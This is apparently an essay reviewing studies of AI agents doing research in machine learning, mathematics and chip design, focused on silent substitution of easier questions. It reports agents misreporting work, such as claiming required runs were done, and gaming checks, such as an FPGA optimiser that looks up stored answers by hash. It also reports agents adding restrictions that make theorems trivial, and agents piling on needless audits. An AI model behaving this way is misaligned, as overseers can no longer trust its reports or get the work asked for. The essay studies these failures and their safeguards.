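The paper also presented an alarm that partly works, using only the model's predictions. It would apply to almost any model, so it was not the kind the scientist asked for. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

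The TabPFN paper therefore meets the disclosure test but not the bearing test. It resembles the invented report with a broad title and an honest explanation underneath, except that its overclaim is negative. Careful documentation of each experiment did not prevent the overclaim, and the many caveats may have hidden it. Africa complained that the persona paper was so "heavily hedged" that he could hardly tell what the agent had done.

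The persona paper has a similar gap. Its agent deserves credit for running a fair comparison that overturned its own headline claim. But for the required test of untrained behaviour, the agent trained the model on harmless styles, such as a cheerful or formal tone, and checked whether the model then did anything harmful. The model did not, which the agent's AI reviewer called "close to definitional". The test met the requirement only nominally, because it could hardly have had any other result.

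### What each design can establish

Lee and colleagues can identify which required parts of a study are missing because their scientists wrote down the requirements, and they can compare agents on the same problems. They are less able to judge the quality of the research. The automated judge's assessments matched only about two-thirds of the scientists' criticisms of quality and impact, counting only criticisms that its rubrics covered. For example, one scientist complained that a paper listed earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, but the judge rated the same discussion as substantive.

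Kirgis and colleagues have better judges of quality but only two questions, so they can't estimate how often agents narrow a question. Their reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have affected their reviews. Africa, for example, wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create a space of personas that people could search when training future models. The agent's instructions did not mention that purpose, so if the comment influenced his score, he was judging the agent on a question it had not been asked. He said he would leave this comment out of a real review, and most of his other criticisms don't depend on it.

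Some of the researchers on the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly without human help. One of them co-authored the original TabPFN paper and reviewed agents' papers. The researchers disclose all this and have released most of the material for others to check. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the study, they say they would like to include people who disagree with them in the core team next time.

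Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both studies and received seemingly contradictory verdicts on its honesty. All 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check, while Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in either of its papers in their study. The verdicts differ partly because a single wrong statement about the code fails a paper on the integrity check, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for distortions that made a conclusion more attractive. They had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work.

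The tasks may also explain some of it. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* gave agents long lists of required runs and records, and an agent that skips an item on such a list can easily claim to have done it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a broad question and few fixed requirements, so they could settle for a smaller claim without saying anything false.

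## Case reports from mathematics and chip design

Mathematical questions have exact wording, so silent substitution should be easy to spot by comparing the question with the theorem that is supposed to answer it. But the written question sometimes differs from the one its author had in mind, and a correct proof can then answer the written question while leaving the intended one open.

Many recent examples involve unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved, and people had begun trying AI systems on the rest.

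### The missing bound in problem 728

Problem 728 is about factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Erdős had shown that if a! b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a fixed multiple of log n. The problem multiplies n! by an extra factor, which makes the division easier, and asks how far a + b can exceed n in that case. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems in a form that computers can check, gives an original and a corrected version. In ordinary notation they are roughly as follows:

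- Original: for all positive ε and C, are there whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n?
- Corrected: for all small enough positive ε, and all positive C and C′ with C < C′, are there such numbers with n + C log n < a + b < n + C′ log n?

The original version is trivial if one reads it literally. Let a and b both equal n. Then a! b! and n! (a + b − n)! are the same number, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large. (This works for every ε below 1. For a larger ε, let n be 1 and choose large a and b whose sum is a prime number.)

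The question is how large the excess of a + b over n can get, but an upper limit on it excludes choices such as a = b = n, where the excess is huge for an uninteresting reason. Suppose n is 1,000,000, C is 1 and C′ is 2. Since log n is about 13.8, a + b has to exceed n by between 14 and 27, whereas the trivial choice exceeds it by a million. With the limit, a solver has to make the division work with a and b both well below n. A small example is a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, because 7! × 5! = 604,800 goes into 10! × 2! = 7,257,600 exactly 12 times.

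*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that he had a proof from an AI system. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, had used it to write a proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof.

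The proof settled one version of the problem, but the website's wording was vague and nobody knew whether Erdős had meant that version. People on the site's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result, and they agreed on which version they thought Erdős had intended. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It replied that it could, and Aristotle produced a formal proof the next day.

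In the new proof, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so k is the excess (the small example above has m = 5 and k = 2). The primes can then be checked one at a time. After some terms cancel, the division works for a prime p if adding m to itself in base p produces enough carries and none of the k numbers just after m is divisible by an unusually high power of p. A counting argument shows that for every large M, some m between M and 2M meets both conditions for all the relevant primes.

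Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the accompanying formal statement, so it could not have detected the problem with the first proof. People who knew the subject had to judge whether that statement was the right one, which they could do because the exact theorem was public. Erdős couldn't confirm their interpretation, so a little doubt remains. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) therefore lists the result as an affirmative answer to a "strengthened formulation" and notes that the original statement is ambiguous.

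According to Sothanaphan, this was the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by an AI system on its own. The problem was not very hard. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as open but minor, and Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work the proof resembles, soon obtained very similar results by extending his own method.

### Seven hundred open problems

A larger study by Google DeepMind suggests that such mismatches are common among the problems AI systems manage to solve. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that the website still listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and checks its own arguments in ordinary language. It returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct. Mathematicians could reach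 a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. Feng and colleagues describe these answers as technically valid but mathematically meaningless.

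Most of the misreadings concerned definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia these explanations, so it often used a different valid meaning of a technical term. One such term was "convolution", which means combining two sequences by multiplying pairs of terms and adding up the products. In an additive convolution, the positions of the paired terms add up to a given number, while in a Dirichlet convolution they multiply to it. For the number 6, the first pairs position 2 with position 4, and the second pairs position 2 with position 3. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition or written something incorrectly.

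The team therefore shares the blame for many of the 50, much as Kimball's engineer did when he described his numbers badly. But an agent can state which definition it is using, so an expert who knows the intended one can quickly see the mismatch.

Aletheia could have misread far fewer than four in five of the problems and still produced the 50 out of 63. Open problems are usually hard, so an agent's correct answers will be concentrated on the few that a misreading makes easy. Suppose an agent misreads 49 of 700 problems in a way that makes them easy, solves all 49, and also solves 13 of the others as intended. It has made this mistake on only 7% of the problems, but 79% of its correct answers are to the wrong question.

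Aletheia's own checker had passed all 50 off-target answers, so human mathematicians had to find them. The last part of the project was the longest and hardest. Experts checked whether the surviving answers addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published a solution. The team at one point thought it had nine new solutions, but ended with five. The other eight of the 13 on-target answers were already in the literature. The companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), counts only four new solutions, and rates the novelty of three as negligible and of the fourth as minor.

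On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, Feng and colleagues emphasised the full breakdown of their results on open Erdős problems. A less careful team could have announced 63 correct answers, and each proof would have passed a check of its logic.

They also describe a problem where answering the question exactly as written was not enough. Problem 75 is to find an infinite graph (a network of points and links) with two properties. Colouring its points so that linked points have different colours must take ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, and every large finite part of the graph must contain many points with no links between them. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, and Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial answer.

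After consulting outside experts, the team learned that the paper itself was wrong, because Erdős should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Aletheia had also tackled a stronger version of the problem. Its proof, once the mathematicians had repaired it, uses a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, so it doesn't settle the intended question. Comparing the answer with the website, or even with Erdős's paper, would not have revealed this, because both contained the same mistake.

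### When the computer checks a different statement

Writing a question in Lean before anyone tries to answer it removes the ambiguity, but the translation can introduce errors. *Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. In 252 of these (87%), the source was accurate and the translator had made a mistake. In 23, the source relied on an unstated convention, and in 16, including Problem 728, the source was faulty.

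Some of the mistakes are easy to make. One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 7. In Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and a computer could have proved almost any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients". Lean's whole numbers start at zero, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, which surprises people who expect −2.

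*h1* (2026) reports more defects from an audit of the same collection. Problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle formed by points in a set, but the formal version allowed the same point to serve as two corners, which gives a triangle with no area. Other problems ask for a number and let the solver fill it in. If the question is "What is the smallest n with this property?", a solver may be able to define its answer as "the smallest n with this property" and then correctly prove that the two are equal.

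Vaught's conjecture, in logic, is another example. It concerns how many different structures can satisfy certain mathematical theories. One form states that this number, if uncountable, must be as large as the number of points on a line. The continuum hypothesis, which mathematicians can neither prove nor refute from the usual axioms, rules out any smaller uncountable size. This form of the conjecture therefore follows immediately from the hypothesis, which is why *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, dropped this form.

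The kernel would accept a valid proof of any of these statements, so the contributors to Formal Conjectures use other checks. They add small test statements with known answers. For example, a test that 3x² + 5x + 7 counts as having odd coefficients would have failed immediately. They also run AlphaProof, an automated theorem prover, on the collection to search for both proofs and disproofs. People who inspect its results mostly find faulty statements, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the question. If anyone claims to have proved an open conjecture, a person checks whether the formal statement matches the intended one.

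Most mismatches don't make a problem easier. In an audit of 100 statements, mostly from solved problems and supporting tests, at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. A mismatch can also be harmless. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also covered the original problem.

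A formal statement is most useful when somebody other than the solver wrote it beforehand. OpenAI recently announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the company's Lean version used the collection's existing statement and changed only technical details such as notation. Readers could therefore check that OpenAI had not replaced the question with an easier one, much as they can with a preregistered study.

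### Eight trials at Fudan University

Chip designers can also check many results by computer, with programs that compare circuits, estimate delays and measure wire length. In eight trials at Fudan University in Shanghai, such programs did not always test what the researchers wanted to know. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one faculty member and seven students gave AI agents research questions about chip design software. Several of the topics were new to the researchers, and some of the students had never published a paper.

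The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers chose the trials and incidents they describe, and they judged their own work. They disclose that AI generated all the paper's text, although people checked the material. They don't report how often agents changed a question, and they ran no trials without their safeguards for comparison. Their cases can show how a substitution happens and how somebody catches it, but not how common it is.

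The main safeguard was an acceptance gate. For each trial, the researchers specified what counted as reaching the goal and left the method to the agents. A theoretical goal might be a general construction with a proven guarantee, and a practical one might be a working program that beats a fixed competitor. An agent could not pass the gate by handling only some inputs or improving a proxy. Such changes "required an explicit decision about the question", which the agent could not make within its own search.

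The gate let agents study simpler problems along the way. The researchers could keep a correct intermediate result, but the agent still had to continue towards the original goal. In several campaigns, an agent could stop only after it had done at least eight hours of substantive work and its result had been accepted.

The agent that produced a result also did not decide whether it passed. For programs, the researchers wrote separate tests that the agent could not change. For proofs, independent evaluators tried to refute the argument, find the limits of its scope and locate earlier work. They judged the proof or the running program, not the agent's description of it. This should make it harder for an agent to present a limited check as a complete one, the most common fault in the logs that Lee and colleagues read.

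The researchers also told some agents that "The final goal is achievable", so that they would not give up early and write a survey of why the task was hard. Nobody knew whether this was true of every goal. The statement was meant to guide the search, and agents could not use it as an assumption in a proof. Such an instruction is probably unwise without a strict gate, because an agent told that it can reach a goal may redefine the goal if it can't.

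### The optimiser with stored answers

One trial concerned FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after they leave the factory. The agents were supposed to develop a program that improves any circuit for such a chip. An early version passed hundreds of checks that it ran and that each circuit it returned did the same job as the one it received.

The program computed a short code, or hash, from the input and used it to look up a good solution in an archive instead of improving circuits. The researchers discovered this when they tried inputs that were missing from the archive. The earlier checks had correctly shown that the stored circuits worked, but they hadn't tested the method that was supposed to produce them. Hundreds more checks on stored inputs would not have revealed the problem.

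This is close to a textbook case of silent substitution. The question changed from "Can this program improve circuits it has not seen?" to "Does this program return good circuits for these inputs?" The remedy is to withhold some inputs from the agent until the test, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. After the failure, the researchers developed an actual optimisation method.

### An exact answer from the wrong model

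In another trial, the agents worked on remapping, or replacing parts of a circuit with alternatives that do the same job. Measuring the real effect of each replacement is slow because the software first has to compute where everything goes on the chip, so the remapping program relied on estimates of the physical behaviour. The agents developed an exact optimiser that found the best circuit according to these estimates, but the finished design could be worse.

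A likely reason is that an optimiser tends to select options whose estimates are too good. Suppose the current version of a part has an estimated and actual delay of 10 units, and an alternative has an estimated delay of 9 but an actual delay of 12. An exact optimiser will always choose the alternative, while a less exact one might miss it.

The researchers found the mismatch when they ran the full physical design process. Neither checking the optimiser's mathematics, which was right, nor running more tests against the same estimates would have revealed it. The problem was also not easy to fix. The researchers suggested feeding information about electrical resistance and capacitance back into the program, but this did not improve the results.

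A milder substitution occurred in a trial on clock trees, the wiring that carries a chip's timing signal. The agents found mathematical certificates that reduced the number of times a program had to call a slow solver. In a separate comparison, however, solving the whole problem at once was faster. The number of calls had seemed a reasonable proxy for running time, and only comparing total running times could show that it wasn't.

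### Too many checks

The Fudan researchers often had to ask for fewer checks, though these failures might seem to call for more. Their agents kept adding audits and documentation after the matter was settled, which displaced the research. Of 16 interventions the researchers selected from a trial on simplifying circuit logic, four cut back on review or procedure.

Zhu and colleagues cite a similar finding from software engineering. Encouraging GPT-5.2 to write tests increased its output by 19.8%, but it solved 359 of 500 tasks either way. In their own trials, they judged a check by whether its result could change the next decision. Finding one circuit missing from the archive could change it, but another hundred comparisons of stored circuits could not.

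### Restricted theorems and a partial result

The trial on placement had a more ambitious goal. A placement program decides where a chip's components go, so that the wires are short and no area is too crowded. Experts have refined these programs for years, and the researchers wanted a complete one that was 5% better. At some points, the agents added restrictions that made their theorems easy to prove but no longer about the intended problem.

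To invent an example, a theorem might give a guarantee that holds only if no two components need a wire between them. If its proof were valid, neither a proof checker nor a search for counterexamples within the restricted class would find anything wrong. A person had to compare a theorem's conditions with the original goal, and the researchers rejected the restrictions on that basis. This preserved the original question but didn't solve it. The agents produced some restricted theorems and useful components, but the finished program missed the 5% target on both sets of test designs.

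A trial on wiring went better, partly because the researchers asked for an approximate solution and an exact one separately. The task was to connect a starting point to many terminals using only horizontal and vertical wires. Sharing wires between terminals reduces the total length, but the signal may have to take a detour to reach some of them. The researchers wanted a tree that balances total length against detours.

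The agents first proposed a guarantee that a counterexample showed to be false. Fifty-three minutes later they had a construction that keeps both the total wire length and the length of the path to a terminal within twice their theoretical minimums. For instance, if the lower bounds were 100 millimetres for the total wire and 30 millimetres for the path, their tree would need at most 200 and 60 millimetres. The researchers later reconstructed the proof themselves.

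This took 4.8 hours from the start of the search for an approximation. Meanwhile, other agents looked for a method that finds the exact best tree and stays fast as the number of terminals grows. Two attempts had failed after about 19 and 22 hours. The approximate construction is a general result with a known margin of error, so it is valuable in its own right. Zhu and colleagues report it as an approximation and list the exact problem as unresolved.
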